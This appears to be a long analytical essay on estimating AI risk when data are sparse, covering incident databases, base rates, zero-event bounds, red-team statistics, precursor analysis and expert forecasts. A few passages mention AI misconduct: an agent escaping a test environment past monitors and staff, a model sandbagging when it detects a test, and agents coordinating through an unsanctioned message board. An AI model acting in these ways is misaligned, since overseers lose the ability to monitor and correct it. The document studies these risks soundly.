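The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit news articles about AI failures, and human editors decide whether each article describes an incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents built from 5,866 submissions. Only 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of those submissions. The group was even narrower in May 2024, when four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The Guardian was the most common source, followed by The Verge and The New York Times.

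The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards and everything else. The monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news months later, for instance when a lawsuit begins, can enter as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general patterns rather than single events.

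In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates and reports in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed earlier in the year.

All three rely on public reports, mainly news, which rarely explain what went wrong. American aviation databases, which inspired the AI Incident Database, are based on investigations by specialists. The AI database's editors have tried to get similar detail by inviting developers and the organisations that use their systems to respond. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since that effort began had a response.

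Official reports should be better, because a law can require them even when no journalist is interested. But for most kinds of AI harm, such reports either don't exist or aren't visible to outsiders. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports companies make under the EU's rules. The main exception is American road safety. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use.

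### One incident and six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that marks down people from certain postcodes. It would have to get through all of these:

1. Detection. A refused applicant sees one refusal. Only someone who compares many applications will see the pattern.
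2. Attribution. An applicant who suspects unfairness may blame the bank's staff or its lending policy, without knowing that a model made the decision.
3. Recording. The bank has to have kept the scores. If it replaces the model and deletes the old files, the evidence is gone.
4. Disclosure. Someone who knows must tell someone who will report it. The bank has every reason not to, and no single applicant can afford a long lawsuit.
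5. Capture. If a local newspaper does run the story, a volunteer or the OECD's news service has to find it.
6. Scope. The editors must decide that years of slightly unfair scores amount to an "incident" under their definition.

When a chatbot insults an American student, the incident passes nearly all of these within a day, because the student posts a screenshot and the company apologises.

The effects of the filters multiply. To use invented figures, if the chatbot's insult has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and the credit-scoring case has a 50 per cent chance, about 53 per cent of the insults would enter the database, but only 1.6 per cent of the credit-scoring cases. If the two kinds of harm were equally frequent, the database would contain 34 times as many insults as credit-scoring cases. A modest bias at each step can therefore produce a very misleading total.

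Incidents can take a long time to pass all six filters. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date the harm began with the date in the databases for incidents where they knew both. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days. A count of this year's incidents will therefore keep rising for well over a year.

### Why counts follow the press

Recorded incidents may rise in a given year because AI caused more harm or because newspapers wrote more about it. The distribution of incidents by country hints at how strong the press effect is. Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9 per cent of the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository were American, against 5.9 per cent for China and 2.3 per cent for India. Americans may well use more AI than Indians do, but it is hard to believe they suffer twenty times as many failures.

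A single article can also distort a total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one death, and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that between 10,014 and 110,025 people or conversations were affected in 2025. Nearly all of the increase in the number affected came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

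The OECD monitor had the opposite fault, because it listed many entries for few events. It produced 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

Media attention to AI failures can also fall as they become familiar. Journalists reported strange answers when chatbots were new, but few would now. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compare this growth in underreporting with the additional reports that come from rising interest in AI. They suspect that the growth in underreporting is the much larger effect.

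### The missing denominator

A base rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which is the number of opportunities for harm and can be measured in uses, users or hours of work by AI agents. Even a complete count of incidents would supply only the numerator, and developers rarely publish exposure figures.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls, as happened with driverless cars. The mandatory reports rose from 537 crashes in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

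The crash count is official, but the mileage is partly guesswork. To estimate the 2025 mileage, the researchers took the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49 and 68 per cent. Using 49 per cent alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68 per cent would give about 7.5. The 68 per cent figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as other operators' cars. The rate fell with either figure, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

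The same researchers also estimated the real number of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm in the United States. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They scaled this to all chatbots and applied OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly. By this estimate, chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations that went badly grew by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

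Those totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately challenging test conversations, and ordinary ones are likely to go better. But even a hundredth of those totals would far exceed the handful of individual cases in either database. The trend is also uncertain. Using rough margins of error, the researchers estimated a 59 per cent probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, 10 per cent that both were growing, and 32 per cent that the data were inconclusive.

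Trout and colleagues tried something similar for frontier AI as a whole. Their incident index combines news reports, lawsuits and the safety actions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose. Their usage index combines business spending with the numbers of users, messages and tokens. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose about 3.8 times and the usage index about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

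The size of the fall depends on which series are included. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69 and 89 per cent. Comparing only news-reported incidents with business spending gives 91 per cent, whereas OpenAI's content-moderation actions per message fell by 12.5 per cent from 2024 to 2025, the only period for which figures exist. The paper stresses that three annual points can show the direction of change but little more.

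A more serious problem is that the share of failures that become public may also have fallen. If it had fallen by the same 80 per cent, the true failure rate would not have changed. Comparing two periods removes a reporting bias only if the bias stays the same, and Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that underreporting has grown. Their result is reasonable evidence that public incidents are growing more slowly than use, but much weaker evidence that AI has become safer.

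### Choosing a reference class

To turn past incidents into a forecast, someone must decide which cases resemble the one at hand. Statisticians call that group the reference class. Suppose that AI agents caused three serious intrusions last year, and an official wants to know how many to expect next year from one developer that will run 100 cyber tests and a million agent-hours of work:

| Reference class | Exposure last year | Rate | Expected intrusions at this developer |
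|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 developers | 0.6 per developer | 0.6 |
| Cyber tests | 3,000 tests | 1 per 1,000 tests | 0.1 |
| Work by agents | 10 million hours | 3 per 10 million hours | 0.3 |

All three calculations are correct, and the largest answer is six times the smallest. The official should choose the measure of exposure most closely tied to the cause. If agents break out mainly during cyber tests, the second row is best. But if this developer's tests give agents more freedom than last year's did, even that row's answer will be misleading.

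Real incident counts from the same source can also show opposite trends. Mengesha and colleagues looked at the telecoms company Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches, which draw on cases from investigators, insurers and police. Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance rose by 40 per cent, from 927 in the 2025 report to 1,300 in the 2026 report, but those at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell by 57 per cent, from 117 to 50. The researchers think the fall mostly reflects noise and a change in who contributed data. The size of the firm was unknown in most of the breaches, so the count for large firms may leave out some large banks.

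The base rate also depends on the definition of an incident. Agarwal and Nene point to entries in the AIAAIC Repository about a company that trained an image generator on a competitor's pictures and about journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. Counting these might suit a study of AI ethics but would inflate a base rate for dangerous failures.

The worst reference class is one that contains only disasters. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty software update. Srivastava and Sah put that loss into their formula, with a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure would lead to harm. They concluded that each update had about a 98 per cent chance of failing. One case chosen because it failed can't support that conclusion. The formula uses average losses, so it would have to include all the updates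 that went well, which don't get written up as case studies.

### Mandatory reports and near-miss logs

Mandatory reporting is the most obvious remedy, and the crash figures show that it can work. The reports still need cleaning, since several companies may report the same crash and early reports are often incomplete. They would also be more useful if companies had to report exposure along with incidents. For example, a developer that must report a break-in by one of its agents could also report how many hours its agents ran that quarter.

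However, companies report what the rules require. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. For half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, which can cost a company money, but only 2 per cent of harms to society such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent. About three-quarters of the full set of 9,001 incidents involved no company that files such reports. OpenAI, which did not file them, was linked to more incidents than every filing company except Alphabet, Google's owner.

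A near-miss log would supply more events, because failures caught in time are presumably more common than failures that cause harm. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous log at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system and combined with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. At present, most near misses stay private. Among the large financial firms in Verizon's data, 87 per cent of recorded incidents in one year and 96 per cent in the next were confirmed breaches, probably because firms dealt with failed attacks themselves without reporting them.

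Near misses could help estimate the second factor in Srivastava and Sah's formula, the chance that a failure leads to harm. If a log holds 200 near misses and there were 2 harmful incidents, about 1 per cent of failures led to harm. But if staff reported only one near miss in ten, there were 2,000, and the true figure is 0.1 per cent. A log is therefore a poor source of rates unless someone checks what share of near misses staff report, though it is still very useful for learning how systems fail. More entries may even be a good sign, if they mean that staff have become less afraid to report.

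### Comparing overlapping lists

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes show roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear on both. The second list then contains a third of the incidents on the first. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is about 150. The two lists together contain 90, so about 60 are missing from both.

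Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Correcting for missed cases raised the estimated yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those sent to the Gulf, and from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. Because a larger share of cases had been missed among those sent to the Gulf, the correction also raised their estimated risk from 1.5 to 1.7 times that of the others. The results depended on the statistical model, with six models giving between 40 and 53 cases among those sent to the Gulf.

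Researchers have also applied the method to deaths that may leave no record, a problem closer to AI incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) records which reporting systems detected each incident and how many people died. It treats the number of incidents that no system detected as uncertain, so the result should be a range, which reflects that uncertainty better than a single corrected total.

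The main difficulty in applying capture-recapture to AI incident databases is that the databases are not independent. Suppose there were 300 incidents last year and the press covered 100 of them. Two databases both rely only on the press. One lists 60 of the 100, the other lists 50, and 30 appear in both. The estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 200.

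Missed matches bias the estimate in the other direction. The databases describe events in different words and under different dates, so Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to match the records. The models kept records separate when a match was uncertain, which is sensible for building a list but can inflate the estimate. In this example, failing to match 10 of the 30 shared incidents would raise it from 100 to 150. The comparison would be much more informative if one list came from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as insurance claims or confidential reports to a regulator.

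### Bounds and random audits

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which Srivastava and Sah consider directly applicable to incident databases. An analyst calculates the lowest and highest possible incident rates instead of guessing what happened in the unreported cases. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a certain AI agent, 400 of them answer a regulator's questions, and 8 of those report a serious incident. If none of the 600 that didn't answer had an incident, the true rate is 0.8 per cent. If all of them did, it is 60.8 per cent. The true rate must lie in that range, provided that the answers are accurate.

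A range this wide is of little use by itself, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions. For example, if an analyst assumes that organisations that did not answer are at most five times as likely to have had an incident as those that answered, the upper limit drops to 6.8 per cent. Anyone who disagrees with that assumption can replace it.

Mengesha and colleagues similarly use recorded incidents as a lower limit. The limit is not firm, because the databases contain duplicates and unproven allegations, but they argue that underreporting is so common that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably below the true total. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. They concluded that the data could not show whether deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms were rising or falling.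 Those cyberattacks are close to the danger that the Five Eyes agencies warned about in June.

A random audit is the most efficient way to narrow the range. If the regulator inspected 100 of the 600 silent organisations, chosen at random, and found 3 incidents, the rate among all 600 would probably lie between 0.6 and 8.5 per cent. The rate for all 1,000 would then be between about 1.2 and 5.9 per cent. An audit does not rely on press reports, and the number of organisations inspected is known, so the regulator can calculate a rate. But the regulator needs legal power to inspect organisations that would rather not answer, and inspectors who can recognise an incident that the organisation itself may have missed.

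The audit makes an alarm easier to interpret. Suppose a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 18, the same as the test at the start of this section, flags one of the 1,000 organisations. Before the audit, the official could say only that the chance of a real incident was between 13 and 97 per cent. After it, the range would be 18 to 53 per cent.

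## Estimating the chance of an event that has not happened

An audit helps estimate how often incidents happen if there are some to find. But nobody has yet recorded an AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100,000 people, so dividing the number of recorded cases by the years observed gives a rate of zero. A driver who has gone a month without crashing would also calculate a crash rate of zero. A record with no cases can rule out higher rates, but it can't show that a disaster is impossible.

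### The rule of three

Suppose developers have made 40 major releases of AI models and none has led to a catastrophe. If each release had independently carried a 20 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of 40 clean releases would have been 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500, so we can safely reject that rate. If the chance was 1 per cent per release, 40 clean releases would happen 67 per cent of the time, so we can't reject that rate.

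Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate, p, that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time. With n releases:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described for doctors in 1983. For 40 releases it gives 7.5 per cent, and the exact equation gives 7.2. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a particular complication still can't exclude a rate of 5 per cent.

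The 7 per cent is an upper bound, and treating it as an estimate gives misleading results. A safety system that has failed twice in 100 uses has an observed failure rate of 2 per cent. For a system that has never failed in 100 uses, the rule of three gives 3 per cent, so the system with no failures looks worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that the overestimate grows when people combine several bounds. For example, an official might fear five kinds of catastrophe and add five bounds of 7.2 per cent to get 36 per cent. But none of the five kinds followed any of the 40 releases, so the bound for a catastrophe of any of these kinds is still 7.2 per cent.

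### How much the prior decides

To get an estimate instead of a bound, an analyst needs a prior, which states how likely each possible rate seemed before the releases. Some common priors have the same effect as adding imaginary releases to the real record. The uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, adds one catastrophe and one clean release, so after 40 real clean releases the estimate is 1 ÷ 42, or 2.4 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, adds half of each, which gives 0.5 ÷ 41, or 1.2 per cent.

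| Prior | Imaginary record | Estimate before the 40 releases | Estimate after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 catastrophe in 2 releases | 50% | 2.4% |
| Jeffreys | ½ a catastrophe in 1 release | 50% | 1.2% |
| A worried official | 1 catastrophe in 10 releases | 10% | 2.0% |
| A relaxed official | 1 catastrophe in 1,000 releases | 0.1% | 0.096% |

The two standard priors are both supposed to be neutral, but they give estimates that differ by a factor of two. Both start from an average of 50 per cent, and nobody thinks that half of all model releases would end in catastrophe. The two officials have more believable priors, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 20 after the same 40 releases. The record changed the relaxed official's estimate by less than a twentieth.

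*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from disagreements like this that analysts should put what they know into the prior. It also warns that choosing a pessimistic bound for safety's sake can backfire when someone uses the figure in a later calculation, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An official who offers an estimate of 1 or 2 per cent for an AI event should therefore say which prior produced it, since the estimate doesn't follow from the 40 releases alone.

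All of these calculations also assume that every release had the same chance of ending in catastrophe, which is the weakest assumption of all. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Models too weak to do that tell us very little about what people will do with one that can. If only the last three of the 40 releases had been capable of causing a catastrophe, the real number of trials would be three, and the upper bound would be 63 per cent. A model released last month is also an unfinished trial, because somebody may misuse it next year. (Better safeguards could make newer releases safer than older ones, but then too the old record would be a poor guide.)

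### What a clean red-team test can show

Developers can collect trials without waiting for releases. In a red-team test, people or programs try to get a model to produce something harmful, and each attempt can count as a trial. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint, Kaur (2026) worked out how much one can conclude from a test with no harmful outputs.

Suppose a model produces something harmful in 1 per cent of trials. The chance that it produces nothing harmful in 299 trials is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So 299 clean trials are enough if the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing such a model. If the harm rate is 0.1 per cent, the tester needs 2,995 trials. Dividing 3 by the harm rate, which is the rule of three rearranged, gives approximately the same numbers.

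Kaur also calculates how far a clean test should change someone's mind. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean test if the model has a given harm rate, divided by the probability if it has half that rate. For a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used public test, the ratio is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. An official who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the chance of the higher rate from 50 to 44 per cent.

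Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but the 299 and the 0.77 answer different questions and shouldn't be set side by side. Here are both measures for the same tests:

| Harm rate | Clean trials | Chance that a model with this rate passes | Likelihood ratio against a model half as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 520 | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 520 | 59% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% | 0.22 |
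| 1.4 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 25% | 0.50 |

The last row shows Kaur's limit. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds that the model is the more harmful one. The figure of 100,000 is Kaur's assumption about how many trials testers can afford. A developer with cheap automated tests could run more, but ten times as many would only lower the limit to about 1.4 in a million. The limit would be 0.7 in 100,000 if the comparison were with a perfectly safe model instead of one half as harmful.

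Whether a harmful output should count for more than a clean test depends on the question. Suppose the question is how often a model produces harmful outputs. In 520 trials, a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent should produce about five, and a model half as harmful should produce two or three, so a single harmful output is evidence for the safer model. If the question is whether a model can give working instructions for a weapon at all, one confirmed example answers it, while a clean test does little to rule it out.

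#### Trials that are not independent

The calculations assume that the trials are independent, but in most tests they aren't, because testers write many variations on a few templates. Kaur applies the standard correction for grouped cases, which also reduces the effective number of warnings when ten of them are based on a single report. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. By a rough calculation, a model with a 1 per cent harm rate would then pass about one time in five, instead of one time in 200.

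Developers seldom publish enough data to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. The model had answered each prompt five times. The rate per answer was 0.24 per cent if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, and 1.2 per cent if all five answers to each were harmful. The rate per answer is the one that matters to users, since they receive answers, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

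#### A sharper test instead of a larger one

Kaur's most useful point is that a tester can do better by separating dangerous models from safe ones more sharply than by adding prompts. For example, a team of experts might run a full campaign that gets harmful results from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 90%, or 0.11. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 per cent.

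The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how often the team gets harmful results from acceptable models. If the same team got them from 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failed campaign would have a ratio of only 0.67, and five failed campaigns together would be slightly weaker evidence than one by the more discriminating team.

These percentages are invented. Real ones are hard to get because testers would have to try the campaign on a model known to be dangerous and on several known to be acceptable. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out only one trial. The 90 per cent figure would be too high for a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test.

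### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, looked for more information in tests that found no harmful answers. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses today might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they measured this probability for each query in a small test. They then used the highest probabilities to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to get a harmful answer.

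The prediction works because the highest probabilities of a harmful answer tend to rise regularly as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 gets one one time in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about one time in 60, even though the original test produced none. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values.

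A test of the method covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries about each. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries estimated the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The figure was 86 per cent for forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

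Those are good results for such a hard problem, but the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was still a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very far off. A line through ten points can shift a lot if one of them changes. Most of the tests also measured how likely the model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in an answer about chlorine gas, which is much easier to measure than whether the instructions would work.

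Jones and colleagues also show that many queries can together make a harmful answer likely, even if the worst single query doesn't look dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99 per cent.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes future queries will resemble those in the test. Attackers learn what works and change their queries, and the researchers didn't test for that. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. A government could reasonably use such a forecast to decide whether a model needs better safeguards before release, but not as the probability of a catastrophe, because a harmful answer is only one of several things that would have to go wrong.

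### Building the probability from near misses

Accidents that damage a nuclear reactor's core are too rare for regulators to estimate their chance by counting. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has therefore studied their precursors, failures that could have been the first steps towards such an accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts rank each event by its conditional core damage probability, or by how much it raised the chance of core damage. They take the failure as given and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed.

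In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost power from the grid. It shut down automatically, and its emergency generators and pumps started. The NRC estimated a 4 in a million chance that such an event would end in core damage.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how the commission found that year's precursors. Plants filed 165 event reports, and an initial screening removed 141. Analysts studied the other 24 and judged nine to be precursors. They added a tenth after an inspection found a failed generator for which the plant had not filed an event report.

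The number of precursors is a poor measure of danger, partly because the threshold for counting one varies. A broken safety system counts if it raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million, but for events such as a power loss the threshold can be higher at some plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant carried a 6 in a million chance of core damage and didn't count, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. The South Texas event counted at 4 in a million. Precursors also differ in severity, and two of the 74 from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A regulator who watched only the number of precursors could miss a year that had fewer of them but included a very serious one.

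The same calculation for AI might start with an agent that breaks out of a test environment. To do serious harm, it would have to get past a monitor that misses one breakout in 10 and network defences that fail one time in 20. It would then have to keep running because staff react too slowly, which happens one time in 5. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a breakout leads to serious harm. With ten breakouts a year, the chance of serious harm would be about 1 per cent a year, even though it had never happened.

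But that answer depends heavily on whether the protections fail independently. If whatever deceives the monitor also keeps the staff from noticing in time, the last factor rises from 1 in 5 to 1, and the yearly risk rises to about 5 per cent. Nuclear engineers have a detailed model of each plant and decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. AI developers have no comparable records, although they could measure some failure rates by planting test cases.

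The method also leaves out any route to disaster nobody has thought of. An analyst listing the possible routes in June 2026 could easily have left out agents coordinating through an unsanctioned message board, which OpenAI's agents did the next month. The method also needs reports of near misses, which incident databases mostly lack. Its great advantage is that an official can see which number matters most and argue about that instead of the risk of catastrophe as a whole.

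### Asking experts

When there are no records to put into such a calculation, estimates have to rely on people's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for the probability of a precisely defined event. It then asks how their answers would change under stated conditions. In some studies, participants see one another's forecasts and revise their own. The institute usually reports the median answer.

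In its 2025 study of biological risk, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4 per cent if companies also prevented jailbreaks and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

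Conditional answers like these are useful because an official can check whether the condition has been met. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 had already done so. By the experts' reasoning, the relevant figure was 1.5 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent.

#### The record on AI questions

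The experts' mistake about the virology test was typical. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, and by 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the results AI later achieved on four tests. Superforecasters had given those results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

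More recent forecasts had the same fault. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

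It would be tempting to correct for this by raising every expert estimate of AI risk. But forecasters made the opposite mistake about what AI would help people do in a laboratory. In 2025 a nonprofit now called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models, some of them with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with the predictions of 77 forecasters:

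| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. The difference between the two groups of novices was small enough to be chance, so the trial found no sign that the models of mid-2025 helped. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Forecasters seem to underestimate how well AI will do on written tests and may overestimate how much that helps an untrained person in a laboratory. An official who wanted to correct forecasters' estimates would first need to know whether they were predicting test scores or practical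 help to novices.

#### Why accuracy on small questions is not enough

The most serious weakness is that nobody can score forecasts of catastrophes that haven't happened. Relying on the people who did best on short-term questions would not have settled the disagreement in the tournament, because accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with what people thought about long-term risks.

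In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent. Averaging the two would give about 10 per cent, which neither group believed.

How an analyst combines experts' answers can matter as much as which experts they ask. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent and the average is 2.3 per cent. The median ignores how extreme the highest answer is, which is sensible if that expert is careless but dangerous if they have seen something the others haven't. In the tournament, the median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of individuals, which is good evidence that combining forecasts helps. But they did not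 beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and that rule cannot be used for a catastrophe with no past cases.

### Telling a minister

If 40 releases have passed without a catastrophe, a rate much above 7 per cent per release is unlikely for models like those, but the record shows little about a much stronger model. A minister who hears "no catastrophe in 40 releases" may take it to mean that the risk is close to zero, which the record does not establish. If the minister needs an actual estimate, it should come with a range, its source and the evidence that would change it.

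Parry and colleagues' results contain everything needed for a good example:

A group of 77 biologists, biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters gave a median estimate of about 0.3 per cent for the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. "Major" means at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the estimate covers all human causes, including accidents without AI. It rests on judgment rather than a count of past outbreaks. When 65 of the respondents learned that AI had not helped novices in a laboratory trial, their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said it would be about 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

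The top of the range is 200 times the bottom, so a minister who saw only "0.3 per cent" would think the experts knew far more than they do. Adding "3 in 1,000" helps readers who find small percentages hard to picture. The range also needs a label explaining that it is a spread of opinions, not a confidence interval, though the true probability can easily lie outside either.

If the adviser names the source of the figure, the minister will know how to challenge it. The minister can ask whether the cases in a count were alike, whether the protections in a precursor calculation could fail together, or who was on a panel and how well they have done before. If two methods give very different answers, the adviser should report both. Suppose a precursor analysis gives 1 per cent and a panel gives 0.1 per cent. The difference may come from a single assumption, such as how often a monitor fails, and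 testing the monitor would then be more useful than averaging the two estimates.

Before new evidence arrives, the adviser should write down what would change the estimate, and by how much. Otherwise, people can explain away any trial that contradicts what they already believe about the danger. The estimate also needs a review date. The laboratory trial tested models from the summer of 2025, so a minister should ask for a new trial by the end of 2026.

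## How tests for dangerous capabilities err

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform a dangerous task. Most capability warnings rest on one, and people often read more into the result than it shows. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- Ability: the model can do the task in a test.
- Uplift: the model helps a real person do the task, compared with the help that person could get elsewhere.
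- Harm: because the model is available, harm becomes more likely or more severe.

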